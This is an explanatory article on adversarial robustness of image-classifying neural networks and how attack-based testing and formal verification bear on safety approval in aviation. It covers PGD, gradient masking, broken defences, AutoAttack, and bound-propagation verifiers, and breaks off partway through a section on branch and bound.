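# Adversarial Robustness Claims in Safety-Critical Systems and What Verified Guarantees Would Change

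## Neural networks, adversarial examples and safety approval

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving the right output when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. An altered input that produces a wrong output is an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep networks. A barely perceptible change to a picture made a network misclassify it, and the same change often misled a second network trained on different data. The effect now concerns makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices, who want to use neural networks in systems whose failure can injure or kill people. An authority or a safety engineer must first accept their evidence that the network will behave as intended.

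### Networks as functions with learned weights

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph, and returns another list, often one score for each category it can choose. The category with the highest score is the network's decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of ways to prove things about networks, write the computation layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds a constant, and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Their teaching example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, four intermediate units (neurons), z₁ to z₄, and two output scores, y₁ and y₂:

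z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂),  z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃,  y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0), the first pair of neurons takes the values 1 and 1, and the next pair takes the values 4 and 1. The scores are 4 and −9, so the network assigns the input to the first category. Networks for images do the same arithmetic with many thousands or millions of weights.

During training, a program sets those weights by adjusting them in small steps so that the network's outputs better match the known right answers for a large set of examples. Engineers then run the network on separate test examples, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. The resulting function works well on inputs resembling the training examples, but the engineers have no written reason for any particular weight's value.

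### How small changes add up

The mechanism behind adversarial examples is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which has a single layer and a single score:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means one category and a negative score the other. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. Changing xᵢ by ε moves the score by ε times the size of wᵢ, and the attacker can make every such movement push the same way by matching the sign of each change to the sign of the weight. The largest possible shift is therefore

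ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If 1,000 inputs each have a weight of size 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 10. An ε of 2/255 is two brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which is very hard to see. The shift is then 2/255 × 10, or about 0.078. The attacker can flip every decision whose score is less than 0.078 from zero, and no others.

Random noise of the same size does far less harm. If each input moves up or down by 2/255 at random, most of the movements cancel and the typical shift is about 0.0025, roughly a thirtieth of the worst case. The gap widens with more inputs of the same kind, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. Tests that add random noise to images can therefore miss a weakness that a deliberate search finds at once.

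Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this account and tested it on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors got 99% wrong when they shifted every pixel in the worst direction by ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people still read them easily. For deeper networks, they used the gradient to find the direction in which changing each pixel raises the network's error, then moved every pixel by ε in that direction. This single step raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. Training the network on randomly disturbed digits barely helped, and its error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 91%.

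Deep networks are not linear, however, so the linear account does not fully explain their behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where networks bend along a line from an input. It found significant bending even within small perturbations, and more in the attack direction than in random directions. The linear classifier is best taken as an illustration of how tiny changes can add up to a large one.

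Flawed training data cannot be the whole cause either. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained networks of a type common in image processing, with randomly drawn weights. They proved that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the network's decision. For typical inputs, the length of that step is, up to a constant factor, the input's length divided by the square root of the number of values in the input. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and it does not show that every trained network is fragile. The result suggests that engineers have to build robustness in, since random weights do not provide it.

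### Local robustness and the two accuracies

A claim of robustness means little until it states which alterations it covers. The perturbation set is the set of altered inputs to which a claim applies. For images it is often every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

A network is locally robust at the input x if its decision stays the same everywhere in that set:

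for every x′ in B(x, ε): decision(x′) = decision(x)

Local robustness is a property of one network, one input and one perturbation set. Robustness at one photograph of a runway does not imply robustness at the next. A network can also be robust at an input it misclassifies, so researchers usually count only the test inputs where it is both robust and correct. They count these in two ways.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attacks the testers tried. (Some papers reserve the name for the unknown true value over all perturbations.) Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that the answer stays correct throughout the perturbation set. The guarantee for one such input is called a certificate. It may come from a strict proof or from a statistical calculation with a small,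 stated chance of error. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that both kinds hold under the assumptions of the method. A certificate in this sense differs from the certification of an aircraft, which is an authority's approval of the whole design.

Ten imagined test images show how the two figures come apart.

| Images | Decision on the unaltered image | Decision after the attacks | Attempt at a proof |
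|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | not counted | not counted |
| 2 | right | wrong | impossible, an adversarial example exists |
| 3 | right | right | no result |
| 4 | right | right | succeeds |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy 70% and certified accuracy 40%. The three images in the third row account for the gap between robust and certified accuracy. They survived the attacks, which, according to the table of definitions in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), means that nobody has found an adversarial example yet, though someone still might. The network is therefore right throughout the perturbation set on somewhere from 40% to 70% of the images. This range can only narrow, as stronger attacks lower the upper bound or better proof methods raise the lower one.

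The gap in real networks can be much wider. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255. The network trained on adversarial examples classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% after a standard set of attacks, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero, because the proof program could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They trained the other network with a method that also rewards outputs that are easy to bound mathematically. It classified 79.21% of clean images correctly and 68.39% under attack, and its certified accuracy was 65.08%.

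The first network looks better if judged by attacks alone. It may be more robust, since a failed proof is not evidence of an adversarial example, and ten images are a small sample. But only about three percentage points remain unsettled for the second network, while nearly everything does for the first. The second network lost more than nine points of ordinary accuracy in exchange for this greater certainty. A safety engineer cannot ignore that loss, because a network that makes more mistakes on undisturbed images may be less safe overall.

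### Verifiers and specifications

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property, called the specification, or to find an input that violates it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write the specification as a precondition and a postcondition, where every input that satisfies the precondition must produce an output that satisfies the postcondition. For local robustness, the precondition is that the input is in the perturbation set, and the postcondition is that the right category keeps the highest score. Other specifications concern physical quantities, for instance that a collision-avoidance network must not advise a turn towards an aircraft within a given range and bearing.

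A reader can prove by hand that their small network meets one specification, that y₁ is at least as large as y₂ for every possible input. The score y₁ is the output of a ReLU, so it is never negative. The score y₂ is −2 times one ReLU output minus another, so it is never positive. A test of the same network, such as the run on (1, 0) above, shows that the specification holds only for the input tested. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, consider standard testing insufficient in safety-critical settings for this reason.

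Verifying larger networks requires a search, which can end without an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between verifiers in which each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier may report that the property holds, produce a counterexample, return "unknown" or run out of time.

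A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They overestimate the set of possible outputs and return "unknown" when the estimate is too coarse to settle the question. Complete verifiers can take impractically long because their running time may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

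Unsoundness is worse for safety than incompleteness, because it puts a false certificate into the evidence, while incompleteness leaves the applicant without a certificate. The competition's scoring follows the same priority, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

### What safety approval asks for

Approval starts from the consequences of failure, and aviation has written down this reasoning most explicitly. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes. The more severe the class, the less often the failure may occur. A catastrophic failure would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one would greatly reduce safety margins, overload the crew, or seriously injure or kill a small number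 of people. A major one would reduce safety margins significantly, a minor one would reduce them slightly, and a failure in the last class would have no effect on safety.

Severity also determines how rigorously the developer must work. The FAA explains that engineers can find mistakes in simple equipment by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, but that complex or highly integrated systems have too many states for this to be possible or practical. Applicants therefore rely on development assurance, a disciplined process meant to catch errors in requirements, design and implementation.

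For software, the process follows an industry standard called DO-178C. It has five assurance levels, based on how serious the effects of a failure could be: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no safety effect). The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A, braking systems as an example of level B and flight management systems as an example of level C. According to the FAA's circular on the standard, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), developers should satisfy every objective for their software's level.

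An approval also covers only certain conditions of use. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as weather, light, speed and sensor range. Evidence gathered in daylight supports claims only about how the system performs in daylight. In many industries the developer assembles the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

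Two different checks run through all of this. Verification, in the engineer's sense, asks whether the system meets its specification. Validation asks whether the specification is complete and correct in the first place. The FAA expects both. Suppose a developer specifies that a runway detector must tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel on a set of test photographs. A verifier can settle, image by image, whether the network complies. Whether that is the right thing to require is a separate matter: rain on the lens or low sun may change the picture by far more than 2/255, and no calculation on the network will reveal the omission. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for checking a model on held-out data during development, which is something else again.)

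Deliberate attacks fit only partly into this scheme. Safety analysis for large aeroplanes considers external events such as icing, lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, and separate standards cover airworthiness security. A claim of adversarial robustness can still count towards safety if it is relevant to the disturbances that actually occur, because a guarantee against the worst small disturbance also covers every accidental disturbance in the same perturbation set.

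### Where learned behaviour and software approval part

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why trained networks fit badly into this process. Their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, have an interest in getting such systems approved, so the three have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

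The first obstacle is the requirements. Conventional development begins with written statements of what the software shall do, which engineers refine step by step into code. With a network, much of the intended behaviour is implicit in the training data. Nobody has a complete written rule for which arrangements of pixels are a runway, so labelled photographs take its place, along with any gaps and errors they contain. The problem is smaller when a network replaces an existing algorithm. Collins Aerospace trained a compact network to suggest cruising altitudes in place of a heavier conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare the network's outputs with those of the older algorithm.

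Neural networks also make traceability difficult. DO-178C requires developers to link every line of code to a requirement and to test every requirement, so that a reviewer can find out why any line is there. A network's program code is short and easy to trace, but it only multiplies and adds. The weights determine the network's behaviour, and no single weight among the millions corresponds to a requirement that a person could name. Changing one weight slightly may affect the output for many inputs at once.

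Test coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. In ordinary software, testers record which parts of the program their tests have run. A branch that no test has reached points to a missing test or to code that no requirement calls for. In a network, every input passes through every neuron, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can yield 100% coverage. In the small network above, the input (1, 0) gives all four neurons a positive value, so one test exercises the entire network but reveals almost nothing about its decisions on other inputs. The problem is most acute for adversarial examples, because they lie very close to inputs that the network handles correctly and run through the same code.

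Neural networks also tend to be developed iteratively, with new data and retraining, whereas aviation standards expect documented phases completed in sequence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a survey that describes this incompatibility as a central obstacle to deployment. It also cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality, with formal proof, runtime monitoring and restrictions on the system's architecture each meeting only some of the objectives.

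Aviation bodies have responded with the concept of learning assurance, meaning the planned activities that show that a trained model meets its requirements, generalises to inputs outside its training examples and is robust. Applicants must therefore show robustness, but it isn't settled what evidence is good enough. A proof would suit conventional approval, which expects a precise requirement and a demonstration that the product meets it. But a certificate of local robustness covers only one input, and the requirement it proves may be the wrong one. The questions are why authorities and engineers doubt that a network is robust when it has withstood every attack its developers tried, and what a proof would add to the evidence for an approval.

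## Why surviving known attacks is weak evidence

A developer who claims that a network is robust has usually tried to fool it and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the developer searched for attacks, and the searches behind published robustness claims have often been inadequate.

### Attacks as optimisation

Testers treat the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. They choose a loss function L(x, y), which grows as the network's output for the input x moves away from the correct category y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. They then look for the point in the perturbation set where the loss is highest.

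The single gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues is a crude way to search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It takes many small steps:

x⁰ = a random point in B(x, ε)

xᵗ⁺¹ = Proj( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇L holds one number for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The tester keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, Proj, then returns any pixel that has left the perturbation set to the nearest permitted value. (The method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

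With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel with brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may take values from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive for three steps, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step takes it to 106. The other pixels move at the same time, and the tester recalculates the gradient after every step because the network is nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the image changes.

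The loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation set, and an attack that climbs the loss may stop at a low one. Testers therefore restart the attack from other random points and count the network as robust at an image only if every run fails.

Stronger attacks give lower robustness scores. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. The single-step attack made the same network look ten points more robust than the twenty-step attack did.

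### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves a weakness, since anyone can run the altered image through the network and see the wrong answer, but a failed attack shows only that the images it tried do not fool the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With ε = 8/255, each can take up to 17 levels, so the perturbation set contains up to about 10^3,780 images. An attack with 20 restarts of 100 steps tries about 2,000 of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no method can.

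Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit:

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy after all attacks tried ≤ accuracy after any one of them

Reporting only the strongest attack's result can overstate robustness. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30. A developer who reports either attack alone claims 70% accuracy, although the model withstood both attacks on only 40 images. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image across all attacks and then averaging.

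Linear classifiers are an exception, because a single attack achieves the worst-case shift, so if it fails, the perturbation set contains no adversarial example. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at one point gives little information about distant parts of the set. For this reason, *Certification of Adversarial Robustness* (Brau, 2025) lists attacks as a way to prove sensitivity and reserves proofs of robustness for verification.

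### Gradient masking and the broken defences

PGD needs a gradient that leads towards adversarial examples. A network has masked gradients when such examples exist but its gradient does not lead towards them. The scale of the scores alone can cause this. If the right category leads by 10, the cross-entropy loss gives the other categories a probability of around 0.00005, which is small but enough to produce a gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no decisions, so the network is just as fragile, but the lead becomes 1,000 and the computer rounds the other probabilities to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD never moves from its starting point and the tester records the network as robust.

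Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient disappears. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to run the model but a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) from 50% to zero.

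Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, so that a gradient calculated for one random choice was wrong for the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Long chains of computation cause a third kind of masking, because their gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

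The obvious remedy was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of how that defence works. By 2020 nearly all papers proposing defences included such a test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate across the field, but they reported results for all thirteen. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

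Masked gradients explain only some of these failures. One defence failed even though its developers seemed to have tested it properly. They had trained a separate detector for each category to reject altered images. They attacked the combined system with a loss function that raised the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong category at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In another case, the developers' PGD implementation omitted the sign operation, so its steps became tiny whenever the network was confident. That attack succeeded 8.5% of the time at one perturbation size, while an attack with a different loss function succeeded more than 32% of the time. The developers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had omitted the operation on purpose, but the weaker attack still made the defence look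 more robust than it was.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. They concluded that the tools for good testing already existed, that no single attack would have broken all thirteen, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This record is a problem for an approving authority because the developers had followed the recommended practice and independent reviewers had accepted their papers, but the claims were still wrong.

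### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove the tester's choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses a loss that divides the correct category's lead by the spread of the top scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't weaken the attack. The other two are a different gradient attack and one that uses only the network's outputs.

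Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but one case, a version that used slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The standard version reduced the figure by more than 10% for 13 networks. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack became the basis of a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020). The leaderboard gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which takes other attacks into account (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). In July 2026, Bunzel (*VanillaBench*, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks and compared them with ordinary ones.

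| Test images and ε | Most robust network, clean images | Same network under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet (everyday photographs), 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard fails on about a quarter of very simple pictures, and its true failure rate may be higher. The newest entry dates from 2024, so better networks may exist outside the leaderboard.

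More computing power alone would improve robustness slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record, after training on 300 million synthetic images and using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The curves flatten near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Better training methods could lower that figure.

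In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on the attacked test set is also about 90%. In roughly a tenth of the cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fit. Part of the gap between the network's accuracy and 100% therefore comes from a badly chosen perturbation set, and closing the gap completely would mean training the network to give answers that people consider wrong.

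A good AutoAttack score can also be badly misleading. In 2024 two researchers proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defended network with the published code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, improving the attack step by step.

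| Attack (ε = 8/255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, with gradients from a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss function | 11.3% |

The defence's rule for combining predictions had masked the gradients, and replacing it with a plain average during the search removed much of the masking. A developer who stopped at the standard test would have claimed more than five times the robustness that remained at the end. Visual checks did not reveal the problem either. In the defence's own evaluation, an attack allowed to alter an image without limit produced recognisable features of the target category. Such features are a common sign of a robust network, but this one had very little robustness.

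### The defenders' reply

Adversarial training has a much better record than the defences that fell. Instead of adding a component that interferes with the attack, the developer trains the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues express this as two nested problems:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training examples, of max L(x′, y) for x′ in B(x, ε)

At each step of adversarial training, the program runs PGD on the current examples to find changes that increase the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The gradients stay useful to an attacker, so attacks on the finished network still run as intended but succeed less often.

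Athalye and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues in 2018 and could not bring its accuracy below the published figure. Six years later, Zhang and colleagues still named adversarial training as the notable exception among defences without a certificate, saying the rest "end up broken". But some defences built on adversarial training have failed too. The accuracy of a network that combined it with thermometer encoding fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone, because its developers had trained it against a weak attack.

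Some evidence also suggests that PGD comes close to the worst case on such networks. When Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Few of the broken defences had such a reasoned argument for trusting their tests.

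A load test on a beam is persuasive because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a network that classifies one altered image correctly may still misclassify the next. Ciphers are a closer comparison, since engineers trust the common ones without proof that nobody can break them, because many independent experts have tried for years. But thousands of experts can study one published cipher, while each retrained network is new and perhaps only its developer has attacked it. The long record of adversarial training supports the method, but an authority still has to judge the particular network.

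Brau adds that tests with tiny worst-case perturbations may exaggerate the threat, so networks may be more robust in practice than their scores suggest. This is plausible when there is no attacker. It is a reason to choose the perturbation set more carefully, but it does not make a failed search for adversarial examples more conclusive.

### Tests an authority could use

To be usable, a robustness claim must state its terms. Athalye and colleagues give an example that specifies an accuracy, an ε, and an attacker with full access to the network. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. Testers should therefore report the number of steps and restarts as a record of effort, and show how accuracy changes as they increase that number. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps and used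 ten restarts in their attack on the detectors, accuracy fell by only one more point. A plateau alone is not enough to show robustness, however, because an attack stuck on a masked gradient also stops improving.

Several checks can expose a stuck attack. An attack that can change every pixel without limit should fool any network, and an attack that uses only the network's outputs should not do better than one that uses its weights. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballot papers, one standard attack with unlimited changes left accuracy at 16% when it should have been zero. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents strong masking in networks with no step that obviously breaks the gradient, so looking for suspicious components would not be enough. The test program *Auto-ART* (2026) screens for masking before the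 main attacks, partly by comparing output-only attacks with attacks that use the weights, and then varies the size of the changes and how it measures them.

Testers can also measure how often an attack finds adversarial examples that are known to exist. Zhang and colleagues used a method that retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the developer's attack on it. The attack from the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" found these planted examples only 60% of the time. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular image has an adversarial example. If an attack that finds 60% of existing examples fails, that chance falls to about 29%, compared with about 5% for an attack that finds 95%. Estimates based on planted examples may be too low, because planted examples may be easier to find than real ones.

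Attackers should be independent of the developer and should start after the developer has finalised the design and weights. If the developer then changes the network, the attackers have to start again. Their work also needs checking. An early version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the stated limit, and one of the defence's authors found it. Zhang's team now saves the altered images and uses a separate program to check them against the original network.

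Independent testing needs software that outsiders can run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers on defences with public code but got only 46 working. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. They then tested whether AI agents could break the working defences unaided, and the best agent broke 21% of them. Those agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, and current models are far better programmers, so the figure understates how much of this work a tester can now automate. The 2020 view that adaptive attacks always need a human expert may not last. If attacks took less work, an authority could demand a new attempt after every retraining, though attackers would benefit equally.

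Evidence of this quality could help find faults before flight tests, and could justify rejecting a weak network or choosing between two candidates. It could also support a requirement that the network withstand a named test procedure, but not a requirement that no alteration in the perturbation set change the decision, because the next method may find an example that earlier ones missed. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe most defences as best responses to particular attacks. An attacker can defeat such a defence by finding one route it leaves open. Tramèr and colleagues accept the same limit for their own work. They give reasons for thinking it unlikely that anyone could push the detectors' accuracy much lower, but write that without a certificate their evaluation "will ultimately always be empirical".

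## How a robustness proof is computed

An attack tries altered images one at a time, whereas a proof has to cover the whole perturbation set at once. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what an attack can miss. A small network classified a handwritten digit as an "eight", and PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts could not change that classification at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found a version that the network classified as a "two".

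A verifier takes the network's weights, one input, a perturbation set and a specification. For local robustness, it works with the lead, which is the correct category's score minus another category's score. If the smallest lead anywhere in the perturbation set is above zero for every other category, no input in the set can change the decision. Computing the smallest lead exactly is often too slow, so many verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a number the lead never falls below. A lower bound above zero for every other category proves robustness, but one below zero is inconclusive because the true smallest lead may still be positive.

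One neuron is enough to show how the methods differ. Let the lead be

f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x, for every x from −1 to 1

where the unaltered input is x = 0 and ε = 1. The lead is 0.7 at both ends of the range and falls to 0.2 in the middle, so the network is locally robust. Anyone can see this on a graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a function with thousands of inputs.

### Interval bounds

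Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

new μ = Wμ + b,  new r = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This is the worst-case shift of a linear classifier, worked out for every neuron. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

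In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the lowest values gives

0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3

and the proof fails. The sum combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x to be zero or negative, with −0.5x = −0.5, which requires x to be 1. No input does both, but the ranges contain no record of how each term depends on x.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin show the same loss with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. Their sum and difference both lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4. Each further layer can widen the ranges again, and for a deep network trained in the ordinary way, the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

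### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the input by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. The verifier first needs a range, from l to u, for the value z that enters the neuron. If the whole range is positive, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if the whole range is negative, it is 0. A neuron whose range includes both signs is undecided (the literature calls it unstable), and the verifier encloses its ReLU between two lines:

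λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1

With the lower line, the example becomes

f(x) ≥ 0.2 + λx − 0.5x = 0.2 + (λ − 0.5)x

The verifier now combines the two terms in x before it looks for the minimum. The smallest value of the right-hand side for x from −1 to 1 is 0.2 − |λ − 0.5|. With λ = 0 or λ = 1, this is −0.3, no better than the interval bound. With λ = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.2, which is the true minimum. Any slope between 0.3 and 0.7 is enough for a proof.

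For a whole network, the CROWN method starts from the lead and works backwards. At each undecided neuron, it substitutes the lower line if the neuron's value has a positive weight and the upper line if the weight is negative. At the inputs, the bound is a single linear function of the pixels, which is easy to minimise by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the result.

The verifier must choose the slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes an older method, DeepPoly, as a special case in which a rule of thumb sets every slope to 0 or 1. Both choices fail in the example. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same technique that attacks use on pixels. Starting at λ = 0, where the worst input is x = 1, each increase of 0.1 in the slope raises the bound by 0.1. The bound passes zero at λ = 0.3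 and peaks at λ = 0.5. Each update requires another full pass through the network. Stopping early is safe because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search for slopes, unlike a poor attack, can only make a network look less robust than it is.

The ranges of the undecided neurons matter as much as the slopes. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a verification between two processors, they replaced some of these ranges with interval bounds, which take less computation. The final bounds moved by 2.5 to 5.6 in four-layer networks and by as much as 792 in a six-layer one. The results were still sound, but an error that large would hide almost any lead.

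A linear programming solver, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, can bound each ReLU with several lines at once. In the example, it requires ReLU(x) to be at least 0 and at least x, and the minimum it finds is also 0.2. Semidefinite programming adds constraints on products of neuron values, which gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation.

One verification method may certify a robust input that another cannot. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) examined a network for handwritten digits on which at most 48% of the inputs could be robust. A linear-programming verifier certified 14%. A semidefinite verifier certified 22%, and often failed to finish its calculation. Using both, and accepting a certificate from either, raised the total to 36%. It also cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes, because the slower semidefinite verifier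 ran only on inputs that the linear-programming verifier had failed to certify. Verifiers can be combined this way as long as each is sound, since an input needs only one valid proof.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and computes a bound for each. A natural place to cut is an undecided neuron, because ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero. In the example the verifier cuts at x = 0:

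for x ≥ 0: f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, which is at least 0.2

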